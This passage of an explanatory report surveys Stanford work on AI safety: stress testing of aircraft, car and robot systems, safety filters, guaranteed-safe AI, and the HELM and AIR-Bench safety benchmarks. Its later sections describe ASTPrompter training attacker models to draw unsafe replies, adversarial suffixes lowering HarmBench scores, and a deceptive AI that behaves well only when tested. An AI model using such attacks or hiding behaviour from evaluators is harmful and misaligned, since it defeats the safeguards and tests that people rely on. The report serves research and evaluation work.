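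The 18% comes from encounters that started in positions likely to lead to trouble, and in which the program then chose the worst plausible flying, so it is not a collision rate. Random simulation of the same kind of encounter, run on a laptop for the same computing time, found no near collisions.

Among 100 encounters of three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions. Some exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages about which one should climb and which should descend. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In rare cases all three get conflicting messages, receive the same instruction and keep converging. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which makes the result less of a discovery but good evidence that the method finds real faults.

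The researchers also looked for encounters that ACAS Xa handles worse than TCAS. They ran a simulator for each system with the same seeds, and rewarded the program when ACAS Xa had a near collision and TCAS stayed safe. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, or 27,000 in total.

| Near collision with | Safe with | Runs found | Starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
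| TCAS | ACAS Xa | 39 | 22 |

ACAS X, the newer system, tends to give advisories later than TCAS, which reduces needless alarms but occasionally leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or turning fast. Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures, because random simulations had also favored ACAS X. Comparing the number of starting positions is probably better than comparing the number of failures, since several of the ten runs from one position may be nearly the same accident. Neither number measures how much safer ACAS Xa is in practice.

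### A car at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to a simulated car driving toward a crosswalk at about 25 miles per hour. AST controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The researchers deliberately used a simple, flawed driving program that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

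In one scenario, a pedestrian started some way back from the road and kept walking at a nearly constant speed. The car reacted too late and was clearly at fault. Designers could fix this by having it monitor the sidewalk as well. In the two other scenarios, a pedestrian turned toward the car and walked into it, which gave the designers nothing to fix. Koren and colleagues suggested counting only crashes for which the car is responsible, but that would require a formal definition of blame in traffic.

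They also compared tree search with a neural network that learned to choose the disturbances. The network found a more probable crash in all three scenarios. They reported that it needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as tree search, but the figure was 43% in the scenario where the car was at fault. Their totals for tree search are also 100 times the average for a single run, to allow for the number of runs needed to trust the result. In the at-fault scenario, a single run of tree search found a crash after about 18,500 steps, while the network took 800,000 to converge. The network's advantage was much clearer in the harder scenarios.

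### From finding a failure to estimating its probability

A tester can look for any failure, look for the most likely failure, or estimate the total probability of failure. Looking for any failure, which engineers call falsification, makes sense when there should be none. It is less useful for a car in city traffic, where "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash," as Anthony Corso, then the Center for AI Safety's executive director, said in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022). *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which Corso had recently published with colleagues at Stanford and NASA, covered nine available tools. One could look for the most likely failure, another could estimate probabilities, and the other seven offered only falsification.

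Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure limits how likely any other failure can be. It does not give the total probability of failure, since a million different failures with a probability of one in a billion each would add up to one in a thousand.

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the total probability of failure. The tester makes dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a delivery robot spends three seconds climbing a curb on every trip, and falls over if a strong gust hits it in all three. If the chance of a strong gust is 1% in any second, the robot falls on one trip in a million. A tester would need to simulate more than 140 million ordinary trips to estimate this rate with a typical error of 8%.

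Now the tester raises the chance of a gust to 50%, and the robot falls on one simulated trip in eight. The tester weights each fall by its real probability divided by its simulated probability. That ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for each gust and 0.02³ = 0.000008 for all three. In 1,000 trips, the robot will fall about 125 times. Multiplying 125 by 0.000008 and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in a million, again with a typical error of about 8%.

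The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester exaggerates the wrong things. Suppose the robot also falls into a pothole on one trip in 100,000, and the tester left potholes at their normal rate. The 1,000 trips would almost certainly include no such fall, and the estimate would be 11 times too low. A search for the most likely failure could help, because it would have a good chance of finding the pothole first.

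*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues, presents methods from several fields in a common framework for advanced students, with applications from aviation to finance and health care. Kochenderfer's co-authors include Corso and Robert Moss, who also worked on the survey, and Sydney Katz, who teaches a Stanford course on the subject every winter.

### What a simulation can miss

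All these results depend on the simulator and the probabilities entered into it, and the computer would not detect errors in those probabilities. If the chance of a strong gust is really 2%, the robot falls eight times as often as the tester calculated. If gusts come in bursts, so that each has a 50% chance of being followed by another a second later, the robot falls on one trip in 400, which is 2,500 times as often as calculated.

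The aircraft study made several assumptions of this kind, including that sensors had no errors and that pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots watch for other aircraft, so some of the sudden maneuvers it produced are probably even rarer than the study implied. But the model of how pilots fly came from a large body of radar data. The crosswalk study had less data to draw on, and its researchers chose the figures for pedestrians by hand.

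A wrong probability does less harm when the aim is just to find failures. Engineers can replay a simulated crash, judge whether it could happen and fix the cause, but they can't check an estimated failure probability of one in a million this way.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Corso argued that confidence in a system grows the longer such a search runs without finding one, which seems right, though it is hard to say by how much. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters without a near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. A thousand passes in random tests would support a statistical limit, as with the thermostat, but a thousand runs of an adaptive search do not, because the program chooses each run based on the earlier ones. Corso hoped that engineers would learn more by testing components such as the vision system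 separately, and said in 2022 that the existing methods were not enough to certify a whole vehicle.

### Stress testing language models

Kochenderfer's group has since extended AST to language models. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to write text that leads another to produce something unsafe. The disturbance is the first model's text, and a failure is a reply that Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety filter, rates as unsafe. The reward also favors text that the tested model would be likely to write. Most earlier attack methods lacked this preference and often produced odd strings of words that no ordinary user would type.

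Each test began with a harmless Reddit conversation and gave the attacker three turns. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 39% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best rival method and 2.6% for an attacker with no special training. The attacker's text was almost as probable as the best rival method's. The researchers then trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, to avoid such text, and the average unsafety score of its replies fell by about half.

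The attacks worked about equally well on all four models that the team tested, which suggests that the method mostly exploits something these models have in common, such as a tendency to continue in the tone of the preceding text. None of the four had the additional training that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests. The results depended heavily on the attacker. One trained on Mistral 7B got average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76, while one trained on TinyLlama got no more than 0.07. The team used Llama Guard both to train the attackers and to grade them, so its mistakes may have inflated the scores.

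The group's more recent work is about harm that users do not intend. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary programming requests that lead models to write code with security flaws. They started from 25 common types of weakness and had a language model write realistic requests that did not mention them. Semgrep, an automatic code checker, then identified the requests that produced flawed code.

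To get more variety, a program repeatedly reworded these requests. A new wording replaced the old one if it led to flaws at least as often. If it led to flaws half as often, it replaced the old one half the time, which kept the search from getting stuck. The team then used the failures to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request.

On 250 requests the team had set aside, models produced flawed code 23% of the time, even when told to write secure code and warned about the relevant weaknesses. In 12.7% of cases, the code was flawed but still passed its functional tests, so a programmer might well have used it. The improved instructions reduced flaws by up to 48% with little effect on whether the code worked, and they also helped on 203 tasks from real programmers. Einstein and colleagues put the average cost of producing such instructions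 at $150 per model, but their figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million would come to $750.

The team selected requests that tend to produce flaws, so the 23% is not the rate for everyday programming. SecureForge treats every fluent request as equally likely, and so drops the part of AST that separates common failures from rare ones. Nobody has a model of users' requests comparable to the radar data on how pilots fly. The tests covered only single requests for Python code. The team used Semgrep both to guide the improvements and to measure them, so some of the gain may come from avoiding the patterns it flags.

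*Adaptive Stress Testing Black-Box LLM Planners* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025), by researchers outside Stanford, applies the idea to language models that plan actions. The program for the Stanford Center for AI Safety's October 2026 meeting included a talk by Houjun Liu, an author of both Stanford papers, on using AST to make language models less deceptive.

### Pricing the risk

Katz and Moss now run Valgo, which estimates the risks of autonomous machines for insurers. Moss had earlier helped develop and test ACAS X at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Car insurers can draw on more than 30 billion claims records, but there are almost none for autonomous trucks and robots, according to Y Combinator's *Valgo risk quantification for insurance of physical AI*. Valgo builds probability models of a machine's routes, tasks and surroundings, and uses simulation to estimate the losses an insurer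 should expect.

An insurer needs the actual probability of an accident, which is the hardest thing to get from a simulation. If the delivery robot does $50,000 of damage whenever it falls, a one-in-a-million probability of falling means an average loss of 5 cents per trip. If gusts come in bursts, the average loss is $125 per trip. An insurer that relied on the first figure would soon discover the mistake as claims came in. For rarer and more costly accidents, discovering that the price was wrong could take years.

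## Guarantees while a system runs, and whether they can reach general AI

Proofs and stress tests are run before a machine goes into service, but researchers at the Stanford Center for AI Safety also work on protection while it is running. They let a learned controller drive a car or fly a drone, and add a small program, called a safety filter, that overrides the controller when the vehicle gets close to a state where it could no longer avoid a crash. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019) describes an early version from Marco Pavone's group, for cars weaving through traffic at highway ramps. A planner predicted how human drivers would react, and a simpler controller intervened when a driver did something else that put the car at risk.

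### A car, a wall and a barrier function

Suppose a car is heading for a wall and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 meters per second each second. At speed v, it needs v²/16 meters to stop, which is 25 meters at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour) and 6.25 meters at half that speed. The unsafe set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car will hit the wall whatever the controller does. A car going 20 meters per second is already in the unsafe set when it is 20 meters from the wall.

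Reachability analysis calculates this set by working backward from the crashes to all the states that make one inevitable. If wind or another driver is involved, the analysis assumes that they do the worst they can within stated limits. One formula is enough for the car, but for most machines a computer has to divide the possible states into a grid. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 grid points, but a drone with 12 variables for its position, orientation and motion gives 10^24. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a neural network to approximate the set instead. The network can be wrong about where the boundary lies, so its answer needs checking too.

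A filter that acted only at the edge of the unsafe set would let the car race toward the wall and then slam on the brakes. Engineers can make the override more gradual with a control barrier function, a number h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car at distance d from the wall, h = d − v²/16, which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

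dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. While h is large it may fall quickly, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

For this car, the condition means that the acceleration can be at most 8(αh/v − 1). With α set to 1 per second and a speed of 20 meters per second, the limits are:

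| Distance to the wall (meters) | h (meters) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 8, more than most cars can manage |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 45 | 20 | 0, so the car may only hold its speed |
| 35 | 10 | −4, moderate braking |
| 25 | 0 | −8, full braking |

If the learned controller commands acceleration at 35 meters, the filter substitutes the nearest command it allows, which is braking at 4. If the controller is already braking at 5, the filter doesn't change the command. The filter doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it could supervise a network of any size.

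It does depend on the figure for the brakes. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 4 meters per second squared, the car needs 50 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, but the filter would still count 40 meters as safe. A car that began braking 25 meters from the wall would hit it at about 14 meters per second.

Many filters also need predictions, such as where a pedestrian will be a second from now. Conformal prediction, which the Stanford Center for AI Safety lists among Pavone's methods, uses past data to bound how often such predictions are wrong. An engineer takes 99 cases that the predicting network did not train on, measures how far off each prediction was and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 0.8 meters, the next pedestrian has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.8 meters of the predicted position, and the filter can keep the car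 out of a circle of that radius. This works because a new case from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, however accurate the network is. But the 95% is an average over all pedestrians, so the figure for running children could be much lower, and the guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, for example when it snows.

### Tests on a drone and on robots

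Mac Schwager's group tested a safety filter by having a pilot try to crash a drone. In *SAFER-Splat* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024), the drone mapped its surroundings as it flew, using only its own sensors. The map consisted of 150,000 to 300,000 small ellipsoids, each with a barrier function based on its distance from the drone. Fifteen times a second, the filter discarded the ellipsoids that could not affect the result and found the acceleration closest to the pilot's command that satisfied the barrier functions of the rest. The pilot could not cause a collision. When the drone overstepped its safety limit, it did so by 1 to 4 millimeters.

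Chen and colleagues also proved that a drone in a safe state always has an acceptable command available. But the proof puts no limit on acceleration, and a real drone's motors have one, as the car's brakes do. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are on the map. The designers added a buffer for small errors in the map, but it wouldn't help if the camera missed a pane of glass entirely.

A robot arm needs many more rules than a car, and correcting its motion can easily spoil the task. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, presented a filter that handles hundreds of constraints at once, fast enough for real-time control, and disturbs the task as little as possible. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Morton and others added limits to a network already trained to control a humanoid's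 whole body, without retraining it. They tested this on a real robot, the Unitree G1. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) points out that their method assumes the shape of the surroundings is already known. Their filter also checks one step at a time and does not account for a shove that knocks the robot over.

A car can usually make itself safe by stopping, while a humanoid that stops mid-stride may fall on someone. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that tries to keep the same robot upright and, if that fails, makes it fall away from a protected area. Its developers acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, and they reported no failure rates for the real robot.

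### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Much of what a learned system does is harder to put into numbers than a rule about distance. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so nobody can write an exact specification for the network that recognizes pedestrians. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) suggested specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, with a rule that doesn't mention the network: the car must keep a minimum distance from every object. They also proposed that the car check, while driving, that the assumptions behind its guarantee still hold.

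*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI in general, including systems more intelligent than people. Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett of the Stanford center, Sanjit Seshia, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. In the car example, the world model is the equations for speed and braking, the specification is "never touch the wall," and the verifier is the argument that h cannot drop below zero.

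They argue that testing alone will not be enough for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognize a test and behave well only during it.

The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
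| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no measurable guarantee | 4: automated search for failures from outside the system | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

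Adaptive stress testing would be at about level 4 on the last scale, and a sound proof from a tool like Marabou would be at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees require at least level 8.

A guarantee can also be a probability. If the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the system stays safe. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, which is less than 17 minutes at one step per second. A long guarantee therefore needs an extremely reliable model.

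### Nobody can yet specify "do no harm"

Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. When someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine, the same answer may help one patient and endanger another, and the outcome also depends on whether the patient follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a formal version of this rule would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could use a measurable proxy, such as complaints, but a system that tries to minimize complaints may learn to flatter its users.

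Their main reply is that many useful rules are narrower. Engineers might specify a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what a system should aim for, and that AI could help find flaws in draft specifications.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, goes further in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that the verifier may not need a full definition of safety. It could check only that a simple backup controller could still recover a couple of steps ahead, and switch to the backup if not.

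This approach suits machines for which engineers can define recovery, as they can for the car. A chatbot also has a backup, since it can always decline to answer. But something still has to decide which answers to block, and nobody has a function like h that measures how close a paragraph is to causing harm. The narrower rules look achievable, but they don't cover most of what people fear from general AI.

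### Incomplete models and enormous networks

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Biology is harder still. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

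Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it is correct. A proof may need only a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a monitor can switch to the backup if the real system departs from the model. But a model loose enough to always be right may rule out almost everything the system could do. Seshia and colleagues had already warned that models of this kind would raise too many false alarms in city traffic. If a car had to allow for a child stepping out one meter ahead at any moment, it could never go faster than 4 meters per second, or about 9 miles per hour.

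The strength of Dickson's objection depends on the rule. Engineers don't need to simulate a human body to stop a synthesizer from making the pathogens on a list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit, which would require knowledge of biology that nobody has yet.

Another objection is size. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers to handle. The proposal can avoid this problem because the verifier can check each output instead of the network that produced it, as the drone's filter does. In *Provably Safe AI*, the co-author Max Tegmark describes another way around it, which is to extract the algorithm that a network has learned, rewrite it as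 ordinary code and prove the code correct. His example is a network that adds numbers, which is far simpler than a chatbot.

Hatfield-Dodds also says that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Commenting on Ammann's post, he called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He complained that its advocates point to closed, well-understood settings to argue that it can work, but to advanced AI to argue that it matters. That complaint seems fair. His claim that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is weaker, because every guarantee depends on a model and monitoring checks whether the model still fits.

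### What researchers have built since 2024

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) applied the idea in its Safeguarded AI program, which David Dalrymple led at first. The program aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper." Dalrymple dropped plans to fund a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

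Ammann now directs the program and sets out its revised plan of May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program ends in 2027, and its first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested one candidate, a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Rules about which data may pass are much easier to write than rules about harm, so a working firewall would provide little evidence about whether the original plan could succeed.

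Others have applied proof to the software around a language model. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof for PocketFlow, a framework for building AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. The proof shows that every action passing through the framework obeys a stated policy, whatever the model outputs. Such a policy could stop an agent from emailing anyone outside a company, but not from sending a colleague a misleading message.

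*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for LLM agents. Programs that translate rules from ordinary language into logic usually produced valid formulas, but the formulas often had the wrong meaning, so a verifier could prove the wrong thing. Monitoring agents as they run was the only approach that companies had put into production, and its guarantees covered only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked most individual unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

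## How HELM tests language models

Researchers at CRFM test language models by sampling their replies, because nobody can calculate how close a piece of text is to causing harm. They ask many models the same questions, score the replies and publish the results. They built their framework, HELM, to compare models in general and later added safety leaderboards.

### What HELM set out to fix

In 2022 it was hard to tell which of two language models was better, because their developers had usually tested them on different tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) collected the existing results for 30 prominent models. On average, a model had results for only 17.9% of the paper's 16 core tasks. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model were not tested on any of the same datasets in their original papers, and several models had no public results at all. Even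 when developers used the same dataset, some trained the model on sample questions first, while others only put a few examples in the prompt.

HELM arranges its tests in a grid. Each row is a scenario, which combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. The columns are seven metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right |
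| Calibration | Whether answers that the model considers 70% likely are right about 70% of the time |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the text contains typos and similar small changes |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the text is in another dialect, for example |
| Bias | Whether the model's text favors some social groups or repeats stereotypes |
| Toxicity | How often the model's text is offensive |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing the model needs |

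The 16 core scenarios and seven metrics make 112 combinations, and the team measured 98 of them. They added 26 scenarios for particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and copying copyrighted books. They tested 30 models, each on an average of 96% of the core scenarios. The runs took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours.

The extra metrics were useful for finding weaknesses. A large model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best score on questions about stories, 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% after small changes to the text.

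Liang and colleagues found that the best prompt format varied from model to model, so giving every model the same format puts some of them at a disadvantage. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model must choose the most plausible ending for a short passage, Meta's OPT scored 79.1% when the endings were presented separately and 30.2% when they were presented together, as in an exam.

### How a weak model can change the ranking

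A grid with dozens of numbers per model does not produce a ranking by itself. HELM's researchers used the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats in a scenario, averaged over all scenarios. *VHELM* (2024), a later version for models that handle both images and text, reports it too. Here are three invented models, A, B and C, and a weaker one that joins later:

| Test | A | B | C | D (added later) |
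|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 90 | 80 | 85 | 40 |
| Summarizing | 80 | 70 | 75 | 30 |
| Legal reasoning | 50 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Arithmetic | 40 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Mean win rate without D | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% | – |
| Mean win rate with D | 58% | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| Average score | 65 | 70 | 64 | 42.5 |

Without D, model A beats both rivals on the first two tests, one of them on the third and neither on the fourth, so its mean win rate is (100 + 100 + 50 + 0)/4 = 62.5%. A ranks first and B second. When D is added, B beats it on all four tests but A beats it on only two, so B moves into first place even though A's and B's test scores haven't changed.

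The mean win rate also ignores margins, so a win by one point counts as much as a win by 40. But it can combine scores in different units, while an average needs a common scale. With an average, however, adding D would not have changed the order of the others.

### HELM Safety and AIR-Bench

Safety testing in 2024 had much the same problem as general testing in 2022. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers had used only 12 of them on leading models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 models on five existing benchmarks covering six categories of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

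| Benchmark | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions | Multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | Short, blunt requests that any model should refuse |
| HarmBench | 321 prompts | Harder requests, such as for a persuasive scam message |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 conversations | Attempts by testers to draw out harmful replies |
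| XSTest | 450 prompts | Harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that look harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process |

The overall score is the average of the five benchmark scores. A model that refused everything would get full marks on three of the benchmarks, and only XSTest is designed to penalize it for being too cautious.

AIR-Bench 2024 takes its list of risks from existing rules. Yi Zeng and colleagues, including Percy Liang, went through eight government regulations and 16 company policies and sorted what they restrict into a four-level tree, with 314 specific risks at the lowest level. The team wrote 5,694 prompts to test these risks, about 18 for each, and a judge model grades the replies. This method lets readers trace each category back to a rule. But the list leaves out any harm that no regulator or company had thought of by 2024, and some of the company rules may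 have more to do with reputation than with danger.

When HELM Safety appeared in November 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first. The leaderboard had grown to 81 models by version 1.17.0, according to AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results. AIR-Bench has results for at least 82 models.

Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. The code and both leaderboards stay online, and volunteers fix serious bugs but add no new evaluations, so the rankings leave out every model released since. HELM still has some influence through other people's work. For example, the industry consortium MLCommons based the engine of its safety benchmark on HELM, as AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reported.

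### From one request to a score

One prompt in SimpleSafetyTests is a request for an email persuading strangers to give the sender their money. HELM sends the prompt to a model and saves the reply. It then sends the prompt and reply, with grading instructions, to two other models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each judge writes its reasoning and a score between markers, which a program uses to extract them. The program then averages the two scores, which are on a scale where 1 is safest.

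Suppose one judge gives the email 0 and the other gives it 0.5, so the reply gets 0.25. The request is one of 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, so the model's score on that benchmark is 0.0075 lower than it would be with a perfect reply. That benchmark is one of five, so the overall score falls by 0.0015. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote this email, although they noted that the request might be unethical and refused all the other prompts in the benchmark. A failure like this barely changes the leaderboard, so a reader has to look for it in the replies, all of which HELM publishes.

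The judges also make mistakes. Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, but it often refused to grade the most offensive replies. It graded only 73% of the replies in the most difficult set. The team chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B partly because they would grade such replies. Both were also on the leaderboard, so each helped to grade its own replies.

Newer judges seem fairly reliable on simple cases. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had two people check 300 of GPT-5.2's gradings. The checkers agreed with the model on whether the reply was safe in 93% to 97% of cases. But disagreement on up to 7% of cases is a lot when the best models are only a point or two apart.

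### High scores and rare failures

Many scores are now too close to the maximum to be of much use. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on AnthropicRedTeam. AIMS marks AnthropicRedTeam and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated. AIR-Bench is harder, and none of the 82 models tested on it scored above 0.95.

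A high score may only mean that the requests were easy to recognize. Kaiyom and colleagues repeated HarmBench, adding to each request a string of apparent nonsense that an automatic attack had chosen to get past a model's safeguards. The scores of nine models fell by an average of 26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.98 to 0.88, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.63 to 0.28.

Contamination can also raise scores. A model that has seen the test prompts in training may have learned to refuse those exact requests but still comply when they are reworded. Liang and colleagues admitted in 2022 that they had little idea how contaminated their 30 models were. HELM's openness probably makes this worse, since anyone collecting training data from the web can pick up its prompts.

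Most benchmarks also take only one reply per prompt, or very few. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on another. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a single try will miss it 99% of the time. Someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the harmful answer, and a tester would need about 300 tries to be 95% sure of seeing it.

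In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) compared the two approaches on about 90 prompts from AIR-Bench. Models with similar scores after three tries per prompt at the least random setting had substantially different failure rates when he repeated the prompts many more times with more randomness.

The problem extends beyond safety. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models tasks that people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of related prompts.

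### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models* page lists a September 2026 news story titled "The Tests That Grade AI May Be Getting It Wrong." The main study behind it appears to be *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford, Microsoft and several other institutions. The researchers borrowed a method that psychologists use to check questionnaires. Two tests of the same trait should rank people similarly, and tests of different traits should agree less.

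Researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the answer format distorted them, then compared the models' rankings on the other 48. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agreed about as well as rankings on two reasoning benchmarks, so these benchmarks may all measure much the same general ability.

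Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they were supposed to measure the same thing. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of rankings had a near-zero or negative correlation. A model chosen for its rank on one bias benchmark could easily do badly on another.

Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or grading by a judge model, had about twice as much effect on how similarly two benchmarks ranked models as sharing a subject did. A model's rank on gender bias in BBQ was closer to its rank on racial bias in BBQ than to its rank on gender bias in another benchmark.

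BBQ is a good example of how a test meant to measure bias can fail to do so. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reads carelessly, and a biased model that notices the missing information will get the question right. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning scores than with other measures of bias. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Seattle research institute Ai2, makes a similar point about a BBQ question that requires a model to keep track of a grandfather and his grandson.

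HELM's own results had shown signs of this in 2022. The three models with the highest accuracy on BBQ were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned toward common social stereotypes. HELM Safety nonetheless uses accuracy as its main measure for BBQ, so a fifth of its overall score may reflect reasoning more than discrimination.

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that safety benchmarks are badly made. Two good tests should disagree about a model that handles questions about weapons safely but is careless with private data. This is also a reason to distrust a single safety score, since two models with the same average may be unsafe in quite different ways. Some benchmarks did well, including OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests and measured something clearly different from ability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more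 harmless ones.

Other work from Stanford reaches similar conclusions. Sanmi Koyejo, whose lab took part in the Desai study, and his student Sang Truong used statistical methods to search thousands of benchmarks for flaws. They found that as many as one in twenty were invalid, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. It points out that companies can use even GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support exaggerated claims about reasoning.

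Stanford researchers also contributed to a review of 445 benchmarks led by the Oxford Internet Institute. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a one-point lead is due to chance.

### Fewer and better questions

Exam boards have long known that a raw mark depends on how hard the questions were. They use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker at the same time. In a safety test, the "ability" is how reliably a model responds safely. A common version of the formula is

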